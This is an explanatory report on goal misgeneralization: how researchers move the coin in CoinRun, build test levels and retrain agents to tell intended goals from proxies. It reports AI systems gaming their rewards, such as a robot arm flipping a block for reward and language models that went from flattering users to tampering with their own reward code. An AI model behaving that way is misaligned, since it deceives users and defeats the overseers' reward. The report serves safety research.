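# Telling Intended Goals from Proxies by Changing the Test Environment and Retraining

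## Intended goals, proxies and two ways training can go wrong

In goal misgeneralization, an AI system gets correct feedback throughout training but then, in a new situation, competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Training alone does not reveal the problem, because the intended and unintended goals lead to much the same behaviour during training. Researchers expose it by changing the environment after training so that the two goals require different actions. They look for its cause by retraining the system with one factor changed. The founding experiments used small video games and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

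### Reinforcement learning and the CoinRun game

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current systems a neural network computes that rule. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Training adjusts the network towards policies with a higher average return. Designers write the reward but don't write a goal into the agent, so people mostly have to infer the trained agent's goal from how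 it acts.

The training distribution is the range of situations that training episodes are drawn from, along with how often each occurs. The test distribution is the range that researchers use afterwards to see what the agent learned. Training also involves random choices, such as the initial values of the network's parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two runs with the same reward, levels and code but different seeds can produce different policies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists random initialization among the factors that determine which of two solutions a training run finds when both do well on the training data.

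Much of the research on unintended goals uses CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The player gets a reward only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps. With the discount factor that Cobbe and colleagues chose (γ = 0.999), the coin is worth about 95% of its full value at step 50 and about 61% at step 500, so speed matters a little. A program generates the levels, so researchers have a practically endless supply.

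Cobbe and colleagues built the game to measure how far agents memorize the levels they train on. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited stream, from which it saw about 2 million levels. They then tested all the agents on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and the agent with the unlimited stream did best. This is a sound test of skill, but it could not show what goal the agents were pursuing, because the coin was at the far right in the test levels too. An agent that ran to the right-hand end and ignored coins would have picked up the coin every time it got there.

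### Three objectives and the gaps between them

Training an agent involves at least three objectives: what the designers want, the reward they write down, and the goal that the agent's behaviour reveals. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Analytics India Magazine reports them in plainer words as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the same three levels.

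Specification failure occurs when the reward, or the human feedback that stands in for it, gives high scores to behaviour the designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

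In goal misgeneralization, the feedback in training correctly reflects what the designers want, but in a new situation the agent competently pursues a proxy goal, a different goal that earned similar reward in training. Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. As long as the bot was right, following it and visiting the spheres in the correct order led to the same behaviour. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the anti-expert and kept losing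 reward, even though it could observe its past reward.

The same agent also showed a capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck, dies or acts so incoherently that no goal can explain its behaviour. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. An agent that stands still or moves at random in that world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, which is better than the heavily negative score from following the anti-expert. Safety researchers treat goal misgeneralization as separate from general brittleness mainly because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

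None of this requires a view about what goes on inside the network. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour can be viewed as solving a certain task well. They state that the agent need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it. "The agent pursues the coin" therefore describes a pattern in behaviour, and the choice of test environment matters so much because the same pattern can be described in more than one way.

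### Would the training reward have scored the failure highly?

An investigator can start to diagnose a misbehaving agent by scoring its misbehaviour with the training reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe this test in a footnote to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Behaviour that comes from a badly specified reward still scores highly on that reward, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. Flipping the Lego block earned a high reward, so the reward was badly specified. The reward was not at fault for the agent that followed the anti-expert, which lost reward at almost every sphere. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) asked an early form of this question in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where they sorted a set of small test problems by whether the reward the agent sees matches the true measure of its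 performance.

The answer matters because the two failures call for different repairs. If the designers of the Lego task had kept their reward and trained on more tables, more blocks and more starting positions, the agent would probably have learned to flip blocks very reliably, because flipping would have earned reward every time. The reward has to change. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. For the agent that follows its partner, the reward needs no correction. Its training lacked episodes in which following the partner was a mistake, so the natural remedy to try is adding some.

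A low score alone does not show that an agent learned the wrong goal, since an agent that is merely stuck also scores badly. The investigator also has to show that the agent kept its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires some non-trivial task that the agent does nearly as well as possible in the new setting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this with a second reward. In one of its environments, a mouse learns to find cheese, and the suspected proxy is reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. The second reward gives 1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner, and the researchers used it only to score the finished policies. Policies that scored badly on finding cheese scored well on reaching the corner, so they could still navigate. If both scores had been low, more training levels or standard techniques against memorization, like those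 Cobbe and colleagues tested in CoinRun, would have been a better remedy.

Real cases can be messier than the Lego block and the spheres. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, when the reward is flawed and what the model learns from it also generalizes badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example with language models. Training that left room for small exploits, such as telling users what they want to hear, occasionally produced models that tampered with their own code to change their reward. The reward reinforced the flattery, and the models generalized from flattery to tampering, so no single answer to the diagnostic question covers the whole episode.

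Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the specification includes. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, which would make a set of CoinRun levels with every coin at the right a flawed specification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* keeps two categories, calling the specification incorrect in one case and underspecified in the other. Langosco and colleagues use the word for the reward alone, so a lack of variety in the levels counts as a property of the training distribution. This narrower usage is more practical for experiments, because an experimenter can change the reward and the levels separately and see which change makes a difference.

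### Two interventions

A diagnostic shift is a deliberate change between training and test that makes the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour, so that we can tell which one the agent learned. The agent must not have met the changed environment in training, and it must still be able to use its skills there. In the sphere experiments, swapping the expert for an anti-expert met the second condition. It changed only whether following was a good idea and left the agent's view and movement alone, so the agent's path could be interpreted as a choice. Turning the picture upside down also took the agent out of its training distribution, but the agent could no longer navigate properly, so its path could not be interpreted that way. In CoinRun, the obvious shift is to move the coin elsewhere in the level, within reach, and leave the obstacles as they were. Langosco and colleagues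 did this and found that the agent generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

Such a shift shows that something went wrong in training, but not what. To find the cause, researchers use a retraining ablation, in which they train again from the start with one ingredient changed and see whether the failure disappears. The change can be broadened training, which keeps the reward rule the same but gives the agent a wider range of situations. Langosco and colleagues did this by training new agents with the coin in random places in some of the levels. The change can also be a repaired reward, in which the rule no longer rewards the unintended behaviour. If the failure disappears when only the range of levels has changed, the narrow range was at least part of the cause.

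Agents whose training differs only in the random seed can learn different goals, so when one agent fails and a retrained agent succeeds, the difference might be due to chance. To be safe, the inference needs repeated runs of both the original training and the retraining. When Cobbe and colleagues measured memorization, they ran their comparison across training sets five times, with newly generated sets of levels each time.

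### Where the experiments came from

Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of the problem back to 2016, and it stayed theoretical for years. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then doing research at OpenAI, published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of experiments that people could run immediately. Under the heading "Objective unidentifiability", he set out the whole idea of the diagnostic shift, which is to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, test it where those objectives favour different behaviour, and look for a proxy that the agent pursues competently at the expense of the true reward. In the same year Matthew Barnett proposed a small maze game with keys and chests for this purpose. Hubinger also followed his list with a fuller plan, in which he used a maze to explain the failure but left the choice of environment open,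 leaning towards some kind of physics sandbox.

When two goals earn the same reward in training, such an experiment can show which one an agent learns. It is unsurprising that the agent sometimes learns the wrong one, but the reward doesn't determine which it will be, and Hubinger's list included finding the conditions under which models tend towards some objectives over others. He also expected that the agents might need a special component for internal search before the effect would appear, but they did not. A group that formed at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, adapted Hubinger's maze and Barnett's keys and chests, added CoinRun, and got the effect with ordinary feedforward networks and a standard training algorithm. Their results became the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues.

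An earlier public version of that paper called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it, partly to have a single term and partly because the old name was easy to confuse with a misspecified reward. Later work has kept the new name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization and "goal misspecification" as two ways AI systems become misaligned, and uses the coin as its example of the former. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires retained capability in its formal definition, so a loss of skill alone does not count.

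## When training data cannot tell two goals apart

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a neural network or a video game. Shah and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice and learns from her past bookings. It assumes she scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 if it does, 0 if not). It searches for weights that reproduce her past choices, then books whichever new flight scores highest.

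Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], meaning she dislikes paying and flying at night, and dislikes stops most. The assistant sees two of her bookings, and both times she took the only non-stop flight on the list. The table shows every flight's score under her weights and under a rival set, [1, −5, 2]. The last two rows are a new list of flights, made for this report to tell the two sets of weights apart.

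| Flight | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Training list 1: cost 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| Training list 1: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training list 1: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training list 2: cost 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| Training list 2: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Training list 2: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
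| Test list: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Test list: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights predict both bookings, but the rival set describes someone who enjoys spending money and flying at night. On the test list, Alice would take the cheap day flight, but an assistant with the rival weights books the expensive night flight. The feedback was accurate, since Alice did make those bookings.

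The bookings constrain the weights only loosely. If c, s and n are the weights on cost, stops and night, the two lists require only that 3c ≥ s, that n ≥ c + s and that c + n ≥ s. A strongly negative s satisfies all three for a wide range of values of c and n. More data of the same kind would barely help, because both sets of weights would still fit after a thousand more lists with one non-stop night flight among one-stop flights at similar prices.

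### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward from behaviour. Researchers have long known that behaviour in one environment usually fits many rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational unidentifiability, is ambiguity that no experiment can remove. For example, doubling all of Alice's weights would change none of her bookings, because it only changes the units. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state would also leave her behaviour unchanged. Weights of zero fit any behaviour, since they make every choice equally good. The second kind, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

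Observing the agent in more environments can remove the experimental kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward, up to units, if the agent acts optimally in each. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible selection. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that when an agent's choices include randomness of a known form, observing it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant.

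Langosco and colleagues connect the theory to trained agents, observing that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent meets the situations that separate its goal from the intended one only at test time. The theory applies only partly, because a trained network is rarely optimal and may contain nothing that works like a reward, as a later section discusses. But it does suggest that one test is often not enough. An assistant with the weights [1, −5, −3], which favour expensive flights but count against night flights, would also make both of Alice's bookings and choose the night flight on the test list, by 5 to 4. That booking would therefore show that the assistant's weights differ from Alice's, but not whether the weight on cost or the weight on night flights caused the choice. A test with two non-stop flights at an equal cost of 5, one by day and one by night, would distinguish the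 two cases, because an assistant with the weights [1, −5, 2] would take the night flight and one with [1, −5, −3] would take the day flight.

### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the same idea exact definitions for reinforcement learning. Write V(π, ℓ) for the return that policy π can expect in level ℓ, counted in the intended reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return:

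max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ) > C, where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

The left-hand side is the policy's regret in that level. Alice's two training lists are non-distinguishing for the rival weights. On the test list, the flight that scores best under the proxy scores −11 by Alice's weights when −4 was available. The regret is 7, so the list is C-distinguishing for any C below 7. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there produces some regret but never more than C.

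The words "at least one" make this weaker than it may look. In the cheese maze, the mouse gets the proxy reward only once, for reaching the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that has reached the corner can stay there until time runs out or go on to find the cheese, and either way it does equally well on the proxy. The level counts as distinguishing because a mouse could stay in the corner, even though one that moves on still gets the cheese, later than it could have.

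Under these definitions, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### How a proxy-seeking policy passes training

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops somewhere short of the best. Let ε be the gap that training tolerates, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 then says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

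- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best intended return in deployment.

Suppose α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and a policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in 99% of the training levels, because the proxy and the intended goal agree there. In the other 1% it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so the policy passes. Now suppose β = 1 and C = 0.8. Every deployment level is then distinguishing, and the proof uses a policy that loses more than 0.8 in each, so its average return is more than 0.8 below the best. With β = 0.5 the shortfall would be more than 0.4.

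If α is 0, the condition holds even for perfect training with ε = 0, so optimizing harder on the same levels doesn't help. If α is above ε, the theorem no longer applies, but safety isn't guaranteed. Suppose α = 0.05. A policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 on average and fails. A policy that loses everything in two fifths of those levels and behaves well in the rest loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 on average and still passes. If the levels it gets wrong are the common ones in deployment, the damage is as bad as before.

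Theorem 1 shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the biases of the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem doesn't model. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or that give reward more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but left them caring mostly about things like food and love.

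### Training on the worst levels

The same work proposes a different training objective, minimax expected regret. For each policy, a hypothetical adversary picks the mix of levels on which that policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that makes that highest regret smallest. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever α and β are.

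The proof starts from the fact that the mix of levels in deployment is one the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret. A policy that can observe which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. Against the proxy-seeking policy from the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels instead of the harmless 99%. The policy loses more than 0.8 on distinguishing levels, so a tolerance of 0.02 would exclude it. An appendix also proves the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must be an approximate solution to the minimax problem.

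It is important that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing return, because minimizing return could lead it to choose a maze where walls seal off the cheese. Every policy earns zero return there, so the agent would learn nothing. Regret is also zero, so maximizing regret would not favor that maze.

Theorem 2 rests on strong assumptions. The designers don't need to know the proxy or which levels are distinguishing, but they must be able to train on those levels once the adversary finds them. If they can't build or simulate the unusual situation, they get no protection. The reward also has to be right in distinguishing levels, which are the odd cases a designer is least likely to have thought about. If the reward is wrong there, training on the adversary's levels will teach the agent the wrong behaviour, and the problem becomes specification failure again.

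The guarantee also depends on how close the adversary gets to the true worst case. If it finds mixes whose regret is up to 0.05 below that, the bound in the example grows from 0.02 to 0.07. Hidden information can weaken the guarantee much more. Suppose some levels have two doors, with a reward of 1 behind one of them, a single try and no clue. Across an even mix of such levels, every policy has an average regret of 0.5. A policy could then have a regret of 0.4 in every maze with visible cheese, and its worst case would still be 0.5. The bound has to grow by the unavoidable regret in the worst mix minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. The researchers suggest that a stricter version of the rule could fix this. Their training experiments on both theorems are covered later, with the other retraining results.

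### Two tests for "capable, but with the wrong goal"

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. each propose a formal way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down.

Langosco and colleagues build on a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer can predict a system in two ways. A "device" description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it reasonably well. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, since anyone who claims that it wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat fits either description about equally well. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers when described as a device, while "it wants to win" is a very short description of it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give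 the two descriptions equal odds beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

Here τ is the observed trajectory, p_agent(τ) is its probability averaged over a set of possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability averaged over a set of possible rules. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is on average higher than p_device(τ). The same calculation ranks the possible goals by how well each explains the trajectory.

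They checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in an experiment that Orseau ran after joining the project. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely beforehand. The agent model allowed for occasional mistakes. A device could react only to the type of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. The four kinds of trajectory did not come from trained networks. The researchers constructed them by rule, each from a random starting square:

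- the in-distribution trajectory takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place;
- the misgeneralized trajectory takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved;
- the capability failure wanders at random for 50 steps, and follows a memorized route to the goal only if it happens to stumble on it;
- the robust trajectory takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

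| Trajectory | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the two middle columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralized trajectory the gap is 15.9, or odds of roughly 8 million to one in favour of "agent" if the logarithms are natural. The capability failure is narrowly classified as a device. The misgeneralized and robust trajectories are both classified as agents, because the comparison detects only that a policy pursues some goal. Showing that the goal is wrong requires the test reward or the ranking of goals.

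The method works on the grid because the observer can list every goal (at most 400 squares) and calculate how a good agent would pursue each one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose a sensible set of goals and starting probabilities, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They mention training a fresh agent on every candidate reward to see how often it produces the observed trajectory, but this would take too much computation to be practical. They also find the division somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents fits neither description naturally.

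Shah and colleagues define misgeneralization in terms of capabilities instead of probabilities. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a new prompt or a little further training. A goal is a task the model already does well without tuning. The model's goal has misgeneralized if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs but pursues a different goal instead. Alice's assistant fits this definition, because changing three numbers would make it book as she wishes. A similar change would make it choose the most expensive flight every time. No such change could make it minimize the number of daytime flights in a journey, because it has no feature that counts them.

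The two tests can disagree. A CoinRun agent might run expertly to the right-hand end when the coin has been moved and given a new colour that its network cannot detect. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its goal has misgeneralized, because it earns little reward and clearly pursues something. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how long the agent would need to learn to collect such coins. If that took as long as training a new agent, this would be a capability failure. The second answer seems more useful to someone deciding what to repair. However, Shah and colleagues put no number on "quickly", which is a weakness, and they call their definition provisional.

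How low a test reward must be to count as "low" is also left open. The constant C measures distance from the best possible return, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this kind of measure cannot separate a disappointing result from a harmful one. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, just as if nobody had played. The agent that followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere did worse than if nobody had deployed it. Both agents have high regret, but only the second did harm by this standard.

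### What a diagnostic shift has to do

By these definitions, a good diagnostic shift must separate the goals, and should do so by a margin too large to be explained by chance. A level that is merely distinguishing may not be enough, because the definition requires only that one proxy-seeking policy fail. Others may succeed by accident, as when an agent heading for the right-hand end of a CoinRun level bumps into a coin on its way. In the best test levels, nearly every policy that pursues the proxy loses a lot. If several proxies are plausible, the experimenter will need further tests to separate them from each other, as with the two flights at equal cost.

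The agent's skills must also still work after the change, so it needs to have trained on varied levels. Langosco and colleagues list this variety as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has only memorized moves will fail in any new level. A simple control is to test the agent first on new levels that keep the reward in its usual place. If it fails there, we will learn nothing about its goal by moving the reward.

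Finally, the agent must be able to perceive the intended goal and reach it. If a new booking site hid departure times, even an assistant with Alice's exact weights would book some night flights. A fair test compares the agent with the best any policy could do from the same observations. In the cheese mazes, the generator doesn't guarantee an open path to the cheese, so on some test levels every policy scores zero, and a raw average makes all agents look worse than they are.

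These requirements conflict, since a bigger change may separate the goals more clearly but is also more likely to break the agent's skills or hide the target. The safest change is to rearrange things the agent saw in training. In Alice's test list, the costs of 4 and 8 both occurred in training, as did non-stop flights, day flights and night flights. Only the combination of non-stop and day is new, so if the assistant books the night flight, an unfamiliar cost or flight type can't explain the choice.

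## Moving the coin and the cheese at test time

When researchers move the coin in CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it in some levels, so the results are hard to interpret without controls.

### Training with the coin at the end

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a collection of small video games with generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent was a network with no memory that picked each action from the current screen image. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Each run took about 30 hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

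The agents trained on so many levels that the memorization Cobbe and colleagues measured is unlikely to explain a failure when the coin moves. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot and did no further training. Agents trained from different seeds behaved alike, generally running past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

In training, every successful episode ended at the right-hand wall, so the agent never had to do anything after getting there. In the test, an agent that misses the coin often reaches the wall with time left. In videos Shah and colleagues published of their own version of the experiment, the agent dodges monsters, reaches the end and earns nothing before the episode times out. They hand-picked these clips but also posted randomly selected ones. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a similar agent in *CoinRun* jumping repeatedly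 against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Going back would earn it the whole reward, so an episode like this is better evidence about the agent's goal than one where it runs past a coin at speed.

### Sorting the outcomes

A test episode has three possible outcomes. The agent collects the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither because it dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues count reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization, and dying or getting stuck as capability failure. In a conference talk, they showed a capability failure that they caused in the same game by changing the contrast of the agent's images. Brown and Young (2026) sorted outcomes similarly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They put agents in mazes with two objects and recorded how often the agents reached each object first, and how often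 they reached neither within 200 steps.

Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on levels like the ones the agent trained on, and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. The first count is a useful check of the agent's skills under familiar conditions. But because the two percentages come from different sets of levels, subtracting their sum from 100% doesn't give the percentage of levels where the agent collected the coin.

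An agent in the "stuck" category can also have the wrong goal. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the trained agent stays on the left and won't go near some monsters, although it could jump straight to the coin. Collecting the coin would end the episode before the monsters got close, so an agent pursuing the coin could finish safely. An agent trying to go right would have no safe way past the monsters. Under the sorting rule, this would count as a capability failure, but the agent may be stuck because of its goal.

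### Coins collected by accident

A moved coin often lies in the agent's path. The standard agent, which Armstrong and colleagues trained with the coin always at the right, collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That rate alone doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin, because a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50% of levels.

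The invisible-coin control is a better way to measure how often the agent touches the coin by accident. The coin stays in the level but doesn't appear in the agent's image, and the researchers count the touches. Because the agent can't see the coin, every touch is accidental. If the agent collects visible coins no more often than invisible ones, the coins it collects are no evidence that it is pursuing coins.

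Three groups have compared an agent trained with the coin at the end against some baseline of this kind:

| Group | Agent | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | PPO, no memory, several seeds | Invisible coin | Agents missed the coin less often than the baseline |
| Shah and colleagues | V-MPO (another standard algorithm), with memory, 10 seeds, 1,000 test episodes | Invisible coin | Nearly identical average reward |
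| Armstrong and colleagues | Same training length and number of levels as Langosco and colleagues, 50,000 test levels | Script that moves right | 59.13% against 55.50% |

The percentages are not comparable across research groups, because how often an agent gets the coin by accident depends on where the coin is placed. A coin on the ground is harder to miss than one on a high platform. Shah and colleagues chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length and dropped it until it landed on something solid. In roughly one test level in ten, the coin would be in its old place at the right-hand end, where any of these agents would pick it up. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, and that an author of the earlier paper confirmed that the two groups used different baselines.

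### What the small gaps could mean

Armstrong and colleagues found a gap of 3.63 percentage points between the trained agent and the script. If the script also played 50,000 levels, luck in the choice of levels can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.3 points. But the trained agent is also much more skilful than the script, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gap could plausibly arise because the agent learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

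It helps to split the collection rate in two:

P(collects the coin) = P(gets as far as the coin) × P(touches it, having got that far).

Suppose the script reaches the coin in 80% of levels (an invented figure). To score 55.5%, it must touch about 69.4% of the coins it reaches (0.80 × 0.694 ≈ 0.555). A trained agent equally indifferent to coins would score about 59.1% if it reached the coin in 85% of levels. Surviving a little longer could therefore produce the whole gap between the two scores.

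A skilled agent might instead jump over more obstacles than the script does and so touch fewer coins by accident. In that case, a real attraction to the coin could be larger than 3.63 points. The script is a useful check on how easy coins are to hit, but it can't measure the agent's attraction to them.

Making the coin invisible avoids this problem because the same network, with the same skills, plays both versions. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it collected nearly all its coins by accident.

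The result from Langosco and colleagues is less clear-cut. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, their agents missed it less often than an agent that ignored coins would. One explanation is that they learned a preference for coins, but one too weak to stop them from generally running past the coin as they moved right. Another is that any object in the middle of the screen affects the timing of the agents' jumps. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by replacing the coin with a worthless object of the same size.

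The failure also doesn't seem to depend on one group's training code. In the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested a CoinRun network that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published for an earlier study. It too ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level. Hilton commented that this network had trained on the original CoinRun, which looks slightly different from the Procgen version used in the test, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. He still had "no doubt" that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The visual difference would matter more if the network had lost its skills, but it still navigated to the end.

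### Moving right or going to the wall

"Reaching the right-hand end" could mean moving right as far as possible or heading for a tall wall. An agent with either goal stops at the end of an ordinary level. Moving the coin wouldn't show which goal an agent has, because both kinds of agent ignore the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish these two proxies. An agent seeking the wall should stay there or come back after passing through it, while an agent that moves right should keep going. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and continued to the right. If it had a 3% chance of stopping each time, it would continue all 114 times with a probability of only about 3%. The experiment clearly favours "move right" over "go to the wall" as a description of what the agent does.

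The network also has a second output, which gave a different result. In PPO, one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which actions the algorithm reinforces. But as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent doesn't use these estimates directly to choose an action, so the actor can do things that the critic rates as poor.

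Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent then ran through the wall, to where the estimate was lower.

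Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies. This is a fair description, but the critic only predicts reward and does not choose actions. In the training levels, its predictions of more reward near the wall were accurate, because the agent had already survived most of the obstacles and was about to get the coin. The critic still predicted reward there when there was no coin, and those predictions were wrong. So the wall is better understood as the critic's cue for reward than as a second place the agent is trying to reach.

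Someone who looked only at the critic would predict that the agent stops at the permeable wall, and would be wrong every time. Langosco and colleagues warn that because the critic's values and the agent's behavior can differ, an agent might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things.

### Can the agent see the coin?

An agent might run past a coin because it doesn't recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place. Researchers have tried to check this with attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the critic's estimate. In Langosco and colleagues' maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. But it was often hard to tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, and they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

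jbkjr and Langosco call their results for the network from Hilton's study somewhat inconclusive. With the coin in its usual place, they found an example in which the map gave the coin positive value, and one of the network's internal features clearly seemed to detect coins. Once the coin moved, the maps generally gave it no positive value, and coins showed up in several features, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. These results are consistent with a network that detects coins differently depending on where they are.

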